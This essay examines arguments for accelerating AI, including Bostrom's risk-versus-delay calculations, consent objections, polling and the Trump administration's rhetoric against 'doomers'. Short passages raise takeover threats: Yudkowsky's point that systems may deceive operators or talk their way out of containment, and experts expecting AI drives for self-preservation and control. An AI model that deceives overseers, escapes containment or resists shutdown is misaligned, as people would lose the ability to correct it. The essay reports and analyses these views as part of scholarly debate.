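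Suppose the machines really would be magnificent. In 1903 the philosopher G. E. Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds that nobody would ever see, one beautiful and one ugly. He thought it better that the beautiful one should exist, but that it had very little value compared with someone's enjoyment of beauty. By 1912 he had changed his mind and held that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some consciousness. Readers still disagree about the example, but an admirer of the machines who accepts either of Moore's views would want to know whether the machines can feel anything before helping to replace people with them.

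### Speed against risk

A value can also support caution as well as it supports haste. A simple calculation shows which it favours.

Suppose that something a person prizes, such as a great civilisation, will end on a fixed date. It will last T years if people hurry, and T − d years if they wait d years. Suppose also that hurrying adds a chance r of losing everything, while waiting is sure to succeed. Hurrying then gives more expected years only if (1 − r) × T is more than T − d, which means that r must be less than d/T, the fraction of the total that waiting would lose.

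Waiting might also fail, because a society that stops once may never start again. If hurrying cuts the chance of permanent stagnation by s, the rule becomes, very nearly:

r < d/T + s

If hurrying avoids a ten-year delay but doesn't affect the chance of permanent stagnation, it is worth an added risk of up to 0.001 per cent, or one in 100,000, for a civilisation that could last a million years. The limit is 10 per cent if the civilisation could last only a hundred years. If hurrying also cuts the chance of permanent stagnation by two percentage points, these limits rise to 2.001 per cent and about 12 per cent.

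So people who want something to last for a million years have almost no reason to care whether it starts in 2040 or 2050. Nearly all of their 2 per cent comes from the danger of stagnation, and only permanent stagnation counts. A country that gave up on AI for fifty years and then resumed would lose fifty years in a million, or 0.005 per cent.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) used the same reasoning on a larger scale and concluded that safety matters far more than speed to anyone who wants as many good lives as possible. He estimated that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, loses about 10^29 possible lives if a future civilisation could run human minds on computers powered by the stars, or more than ten trillion if all the people are biological. That looks like an overwhelming argument for haste, but because galaxies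 last for billions of years, extinction would lose far more lives than a delay would.

Bostrom wrote that this holds for people who value noble character, self-expression or the appreciation of beauty as well as those who value pleasure, provided they think more such lives are better and a life counts the same whenever it is lived. Many vitalists would reject the first condition because they care about the highest peaks, not the total. A peak is just as high if people reach it ten years later, so for these vitalists arriving early gains nothing and only the chance of getting there matters.

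Even d/T may be too high. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord points out that arriving early helps only if the end date stays fixed. The Sun will burn out at the same time whatever people do. But if progress itself leads to the end, for example through a newly invented weapon, then faster progress brings the end forward too. People would lose a year now without gaining one later. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, which gets you to the best songs sooner but means you hear one fewer. His list of such endings includes decadence, which should worry anyone who shares Nietzsche's fear that comfort ruins a culture. Ord adds that none of this refutes the claim that progress is better than stasis, so the stagnation term remains.

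The size of that term depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom worries in the 2026 paper that a short moratorium could harden into a permanent ban. People might keep putting off the restart, or the healthy people in charge might always have good reason to wait and be replaced, as they age, by others with the same reason. He thinks this danger is greatest under a strict worldwide ban, because development couldn't continue anywhere, and smallest when a leading company pauses during its own head start, because that pause ends when a rival catches up. Nobody has measured the danger for either kind of pause, so two points might be far too high for the company's pause and too low for the worldwide ban.

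### Why Bostrom's newer paper favours speed

Bostrom's 2026 paper seems to reverse his earlier conclusion mainly because he now considers only people who are already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. If building superintelligence has a chance x of killing everybody, it still lengthens the average remaining life when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

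This number comes from comparing launching now with never launching, so it assumes that the alternative is permanent stagnation. When Bostrom allows for waiting, the risk worth taking falls sharply. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, his simplest formula implies that people should launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. At that point, waiting another year would remove nearly two percentage points of risk, but about 2 per cent of people would miss a success they would otherwise have lived to see.

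Even 19 per cent is probably too high. For simplicity, Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year. The real rate is about a third of that, because most people alive today are fairly young. With the real rate, the same reasoning gives roughly 6 to 8 per cent. Some delay is also better in his more detailed models. He recommends moving quickly until the system exists and then pausing for months or a few years before releasing it widely, since researchers can learn most by testing the actual system.

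The paper drew strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) wrote that he found accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. In a reply under the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse overall. He also names a discovery that would change his answer, which few accelerationists do. If treatments for ageing were clearly on the way without superintelligence, he thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years.

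The 2026 paper argues for haste because particular people will die soon and want to live. That is a welfare argument, so vitalists can't simply borrow it. Bostrom counts glory among the "idiosyncratic reasons" somebody might have for wanting AI sooner, and leaves it out of his calculations. Someone who cares about the growth of intelligence over billions of years has to use the 2003 calculation, which favours caution. The main exception is a person who wants to witness the event or take part in it. For them T is a few decades, so ten years is a large share of it, but this is a personal wish that most of the people who would share the risk don't have.

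### Refusing to calculate

A vitalist can reject all these calculations by arguing that greatness isn't a quantity, and that a person who works out the odds before taking any risk has already become a last man.

This makes some sense. People don't choose a friend or a vocation by adding up expected benefits, and the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some good things can't be ranked on a single scale. Many great undertakings would also have looked foolish if judged by their expected benefits. A climber who doesn't want to know the odds on a mountain may be making a reasonable choice about his own life.

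A company that asks the public to accept a risk usually says that the risk is small or that the benefits outweigh it. Both claims require at least a rough calculation, so a vitalist who refuses to calculate can't make either one when other people share the danger. The best justification left is that those people have agreed, which makes their consent more important.

The general objection from consent is that nobody may expose other people to a grave and irreversible danger for the sake of an ideal those people don't share, even if the ideal is a good one. For example, a monk who fasts for the glory of God may not starve his neighbours for the same purpose.

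One reply is that everyone imposes risks on others without asking. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and airlines endanger people on the ground. But these risks are small, and most people benefit from cars and aeroplanes. Victims can also claim compensation, and voters can change the rules. Neither would be possible if an AI killed everyone or took permanent control.

A better reply is that people haven't consented to delay either. Someone with an incurable cancer might want AI research to go as fast as possible, and could die if it slows down. People who favor caution should admit this. Neither choice has everyone's consent, so a society needs a fair way to decide between them, rather than letting whoever builds fastest decide for everybody. Bostrom's models suggest that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, but they would be consenting to medicine and a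 better life, not to being replaced by a greater species.

Verdon and Andreessen would find it hard to reject consent, because they already appeal to something like it. Verdon told Hsu that he wants everybody "to be in control of their own fate". Andreessen's manifesto praises markets because sales require both buyer and seller to agree, and it calls for "liberating people to make their own choices". A bystander whom an AI might kill is neither buyer nor seller. Land and Nietzsche can reject consent more consistently, but anyone who follows them has to tell the public that its agreement doesn't matter.

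Consent can't require everyone on Earth to agree, because each person could then veto building AI and, by the same reasoning, delaying it. Legislatures normally decide for people who disagree, and this is fair partly because the losers can try to reverse the decision at the next election. They have no such chance when a step is irreversible, so a government would need much wider agreement to take that step than to pass an ordinary law.

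## Why these arguments persuade people whom warnings of risk do not

Warnings about AI have persuaded most people in the United States, and there is no wide agreement there to build superintelligence quickly. A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled AI, polled 2,000 American adults. It found that 64 per cent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it was proven safe or never built, and only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation.

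A campaign group chose those questions, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the Pew Research Center, which doesn't campaign, got a similar result from a milder question. In June 2025, half of its 5,023 respondents were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned.

Warnings also raised concern in experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), who showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

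People who worry less about AI seem to have a different general attitude to new technology. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Concern about AI varied with people's trust in science, their experience of chatbots, and whether they preferred precaution or unrestricted innovation.

### A small audience with influence

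Nobody seems to have counted the vitalists. The 5 per cent who want fast, lightly regulated development are probably an overcount, since many of them must simply want cures or cheaper goods. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, wrote in 2024 that, as far as he could recall, more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had talked to about human extinction considered it morally acceptable, and about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. This is one man's experience, but it suggests that successionism is more common among people who build AI than its near absence from public debate implies.

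In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, effective altruists, the opponents of effective accelerationists, were 70 per cent left-leaning, 69 per cent male and 75 per cent white, with an average age of 32. There seems to be no similar survey of effective accelerationists. Those who appear in reports about them are mostly founders, engineers and investors. A few, such as Andreessen, can spend tens of millions of dollars on elections, so the movement can matter without persuading many voters.

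### What the experts disagree about

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people who work on or study machine learning, and 111 replied. Their answers formed two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that misbehaves, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The first group wanted AI that outperforms humans to arrive sooner than the second group did.

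Many of these experts knew little about safety research. Instrumental convergence is the term for Omohundro's point that clever machines would share some aims, such as protecting themselves. About 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name, and only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent thought we could always turn a bad AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

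Field suggests that some sceptics don't know the arguments rather than disagreeing with them, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Survey participants also each read one of four texts, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever text they read. A short passage may be too little to change anyone's mind, but giving people more information clearly doesn't change their views quickly.

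The groups were also too small for comparisons between professions to mean much. The reported percentages imply that only 14 respondents worked in industry and 8 in AI safety.

Neither cluster includes everyone who wants faster AI. Andreessen fits the first, because he thinks machines will stay under control. Land and Sutton share the second cluster's expectations but welcome the outcome. Teaching Land about instrumental convergence would not change his mind, since he has already written about it at length and sees it as good.

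### Andreessen against Yudkowsky

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) tried to find exactly where optimists and pessimists disagree. They used language models to break interviews from Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, and sorted these into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then compared opposing speakers and looked for "root" disagreements, which don't follow from an earlier disagreement.

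They found four disagreements between Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, none of them about values. Two were root disagreements, one about a fact and the other about a cause. Andreessen repeated his complaint that nobody can test the case for extinction risk. He added that the case contradicts itself, because it depends on a machine being clever enough to destroy the world but stupid enough to follow a rule blindly. Yudkowsky said that the critical moment comes when a system can deceive its operators or talk its way out of containment.

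In the September 2026 version of the study, the team compared 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments about extinction. About 40 per cent of the roots of disagreement concerned causes, 26 per cent forecasts and 11 per cent values. In an earlier version, which used fewer arguments and gave the models different instructions, values made up only 1.2 per cent. The share for values therefore depends heavily on the method, but it was well below the shares for causes and forecasts in both versions.

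Another reason for doubt is that speakers left more than 90 per cent of their moral premises unstated, and the models filled in whatever would make the argument coherent. A model will naturally add the premise that extinction is bad. But the method can detect a clash of values. When Truong and colleagues compared Eugenia Kuyda, who makes companion chatbots, with the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman, all the pair's disagreements were about the value of human contact. So the result for Andreessen is probably right. He wants people to survive and thinks they will. It would be a mistake to extend the result to Land, who doesn't mind if humanity goes extinct.

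The study also found that pessimistic arguments on the podcast relied less on moral premises than neutral ones did, which casts doubt on the common complaint that pessimists preach. Optimistic arguments were shorter, with more forecasts and fewer claims about causes.

### Eight explanations

If Andreessen mainly doubts the forecasts of risk, that doubt is enough to explain why warnings don't persuade him. But it doesn't explain why people find greatness and struggle attractive, or why some accept the forecasts and still want to speed up AI. Researchers have tested few of the possible explanations on people's attitudes to AI.

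| Explanation | What it predicts | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings offer only avoidance, while vitalists offer a role | Warnings persuade more when they give people something to do | AI texts, but not their readers; experiments on health |
| Search for significance | The appeal is strongest for people who feel they don't matter | Extremism |
| Group identity | The same message works or fails depending on who delivers it | Climate; a little polling on AI |
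| Reaction against restraint | People doubt a danger more when the remedy is a ban | Climate |
| Awe | Grand images raise support without any new argument | Laboratory and field studies unrelated to AI |
| Disbelief in the forecasts | People who agree on the odds will mostly agree on policy | AI |
| Financial interest | Opinions follow salaries and shares | Weak correlations on AI; experiments elsewhere |
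| Relief from guilt or dread | Succession appeals most to people who expect catastrophe and feel responsible | Untested on AI |

Arguments for acceleration and warnings of risk offer readers different roles. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with texts from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and from DAIR, a group that studies AI's present harms. Andreessen makes "builders" the heroes of progress. The institute's text is about safety and survival, and everybody loses if AI goes wrong. A young engineer who reads the manifesto knows what to do, whereas the institute mostly asks other people to stop. However, DAIR presents refusing a harmful system as a visionary act, so people who oppose a technology can also have a role.

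Oldenburg and Papyshev studied three texts, but not how readers responded to them. The best evidence about readers comes from health campaigns. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages generally change attitudes and behaviour, and work better when they also tell people what they can do. That supports the part of the explanation about giving people something to do. It doesn't show that promising people greatness persuades them, because a health message, such as a vaccination leaflet, can give clear instructions without making that promise.

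The psychologist Arie Kruglanski argues that people join extreme causes partly because they want to matter. He, Katarzyna Jasko and Gary LaFree (2017) studied about 1,500 Americans who had committed crimes for political or religious reasons. Those who had failed at work or in their relationships were more likely to have used violence. Accelerationists aren't criminals, and many of the prominent ones are rich and admired, so a theory about loss doesn't fit them well, though it might describe their followers better.

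In research on climate change, group identity has explained people's views of risk well. Dan Kahan and colleagues (2012) surveyed 1,540 Americans and found that people who were good at science and mathematics were more culturally divided over climate risks than other people. They seemed to use their skills to defend their own side. Concern about AI was not similarly divided by party in 2025, when Pew found that 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about it. Identity may hold small circles of accelerationists together, but it didn't yet explain public opinion on AI.

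People also deny that a problem exists when they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) gave Republicans a forecast of rising temperatures. 55 per cent accepted the forecast when it was paired with a free-market solution, but only 22 per cent did when the solution was regulation. Thiel and Verdon may be doing something similar, since both talk far more about the world government that might result from fear of AI than about whether the fear is justified.

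The effect of awe is harder to predict. Paul Piff and colleagues (2015) had some students look up at very tall trees for a minute and others look up at a building. The tree group then picked up more pens for a stranger who dropped them, and Piff's team thinks awe makes people feel smaller and less self-important. That might make someone more willing to step aside for a superior mind, or more willing to protect other people from it.

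There is only suggestive evidence that financial interests shape people's views on AI risk. On Fridman's podcast, technology executives were somewhat less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions, though the difference was barely significant. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed most that catastrophic risks are overstated, and safety researchers agreed least. People's jobs may shape these opinions, but people also choose jobs that suit the opinions they already have.

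### Kulveit on how successionism spreads

In "The Memetics of AI Successionism", an October 2025 essay, Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher in Prague, developed the explanation that these arguments persuade people by offering relief. He asks why successionist ideas might spread and sets aside whether they are true.

Kulveit argues that people who build AI face a painful conflict. They want to see themselves and technical progress as good, but they also hear that their work may kill everyone. An ideology that presents humanity's replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable relieves that pain. Such an ideology is easy to put together, because writers have long argued that humans are nothing special, that machines could be worthy heirs, or that nobody can stop progress. Kulveit expects people to keep combining these ideas until some version catches on, and demand for such an ideology to grow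 as AI improves.

Kulveit's account fits some of the people already described, such as the AI company employee who expected a machine to rule us, didn't want it, and had come to accept it. It fits Moravec less well, since he published *Mind Children* in 1988, when few people worried about AI. A worried engineer can also find relief by deciding that the danger is a hoax, or that their own company is the one that will make AI safe. We can't tell from Kulveit's account which of these comforts a person will choose.

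The explanation from dread makes one prediction that conflicts with the explanation from disbelief. If people favour acceleration because they doubt the danger, stronger evidence of danger should change their minds, but if they favour it to escape dread, the same evidence might push them further towards succession.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could test most of these explanations together. Suppose they ask AI engineers, e/acc supporters and members of the public to read the same facts about AI risk and the same proposal for slower development, in versions that differ at random in four ways:

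- The proposal is either to prevent a disaster or to do something difficult and admirable, such as building the first AI that people fully understand.
- The writer is either an effective altruist or the founder of a rocket company.
- Either the government imposes the slower pace or companies choose it.
- The text opens with either a film of galaxies or a film about office furniture.

That makes 16 versions. Afterwards, each participant would estimate the chance of catastrophe, say whether they supported the proposal, and decide how much of a small payment to give to safety research. The donation matters because people can agree with a questionnaire without giving anything up.

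To test the disbelief explanation, the researchers could then ask everyone to suppose that the chance of catastrophe is exactly 10 per cent. If the groups then agreed on what to do, their disagreement would have been mainly about the odds. To test the relief explanation, the researchers could remind some engineers of their own part in building AI and see whether those engineers came to favour succession more. They could also use a questionnaire at the start to check whether people who feel unimportant respond most to the heroic version.

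Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters shares to trade, and those voters became more likely to support parties that favoured peace talks. Researchers could likewise give randomly chosen people a small stake in an AI fund.

The main obstacle to testing this is finding enough accelerationists. A study needs about 800 people to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. To have the same chance of showing that a message's effect is that much larger on accelerationists than on everyone else, it needs about 3,100 people, half of them accelerationists.

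### The people who give the warnings

All of this also applies to people who warn about AI. Someone who joins the effort to prevent extinction gets friends, a career and a sense of significance from trying to help save the world. Warnings attract attention too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic engineer, posted that people in the industry believe AI may kill us all by the end of the decade, and the post drew more than 150 million views. People who warn about AI can also have a financial interest, since charities linked to effective altruism pay many safety researchers' salaries.

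Critics on both left and right have used this kind of explanation. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises President Trump, describes a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of organisations that push for regulation. Sacks sees effective altruists as a danger to the technology industry. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) claims instead that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. Either critic could be right about somebody's motives, but that would not be evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

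Rejecting a claim because of the motives of the person making it is the genetic fallacy. A fire insurance salesman profits from his customers' fear of fire, but houses do burn down, so his motive is only a reason to check his figures.

Sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show who is right, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI, and Verdon also gave up a secure career for his beliefs, but both men can be sincere while one of them is wrong.

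### The rhetoric in government

American officials were talking about AI in terms of building before they discovered effective altruism. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would be won by building, not "by hand-wringing about safety". The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 summed up its advice as "Build, Baby, Build!" and promised an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once.

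In September 2026, after the leading laboratories endorsed a slower pace, officials turned on effective altruists. The Department of War, as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and said the country would stay "AI DOMINANT". Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, described a picture that an account linked to the department posted on 16 September. It showed Trump with a raised fist over the Pentagon, and the caption said the United States would never be an effective altruist country. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. A week later Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described an effort to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism", although he has never called himself an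 effective altruist.

The posts give readers a side to join and an opponent to dislike. They contain no estimate of the danger and no reply to anyone who has made one. Trump did address the forecast, but only to reject it, telling Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and calling the whole thing a hoax.

杨 reports in *五角大楼高官驳斥Anthropic研究员“AI消灭人类* that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed Coxon's post as fear of data centres and of change. Michael also said he thought people could manage the risks through markets, cooperation within the industry and work with government.

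The campaign resembles Andreessen's manifesto, but that doesn't show that he or any other accelerationist caused it. The administration had other reasons, including fear of falling behind China and, according to Forlini, worry about a stock market that depended on AI shares. The Pentagon was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which had asked for limits on military uses of its models. Michael had led the failed negotiations, and by September the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work to other suppliers. An official in that position might attack the company's supposed philosophy without having read Land.

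The message also wasn't consistent. The same month, Trump proposed an "AI Force" and wrote of AI that "we will cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows". *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026) quotes him adding that the government would be looking for "BAD". Trump was proposing a form of supervision, though in language that a parent might use about a child and that Moravec might use too.

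There is no sign that the campaign calmed the public. Forlini reports that hostility to AI seemed to grow after it began. But the laboratories' own warnings and Coxon's post appeared at about the same time, so polls can't isolate the campaign's effect. If group identity affects opinion on AI as it does on climate change, concern among Republicans should now fall behind concern among Democrats. Pew's 2025 figures provide a baseline for measuring that.

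### Warnings that appeal to courage

Some people have already tried to warn about AI in the language of courage and greatness. Buterin's d/acc offers ambitious things to build. Amodei's January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", described powerful AI as a rite of passage that will test who we are as a species, and he wrote that he had seen enough courage and nobility to believe humanity could win. The activist Guido Reichstadter acted on the idea in September 2025, when he went without food for about a month outside Anthropic's offices to demand that the company stop.

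The results are hard to judge. Anthropic didn't stop. Amodei's rivals backed a slower pace eight months after his essay, but by then they had many other reasons to worry. His talk of nobility also didn't keep Trump's allies from calling him a doomer.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether aesthetic or vitalist arguments about AI persuade people whom warnings of risk do not. The closest evidence is about the environment. Christopher Wolsko and colleagues (2016) found that American conservatives became more willing to protect nature when a message appealed to patriotism, duty and purity instead of harm and care. They measured attitudes right after people read the message, so how long the change lasted is unknown.

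The one real precedent for giving people a heroic part in preventing an AI disaster should worry anyone who wants to repeat it. Yudkowsky spent the 2000s telling gifted young people that the fate of the world depended on how someone built superintelligence, and some of them concluded that they should build it. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate the technology, because he got many people interested in it, helped DeepMind find funding, and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI.
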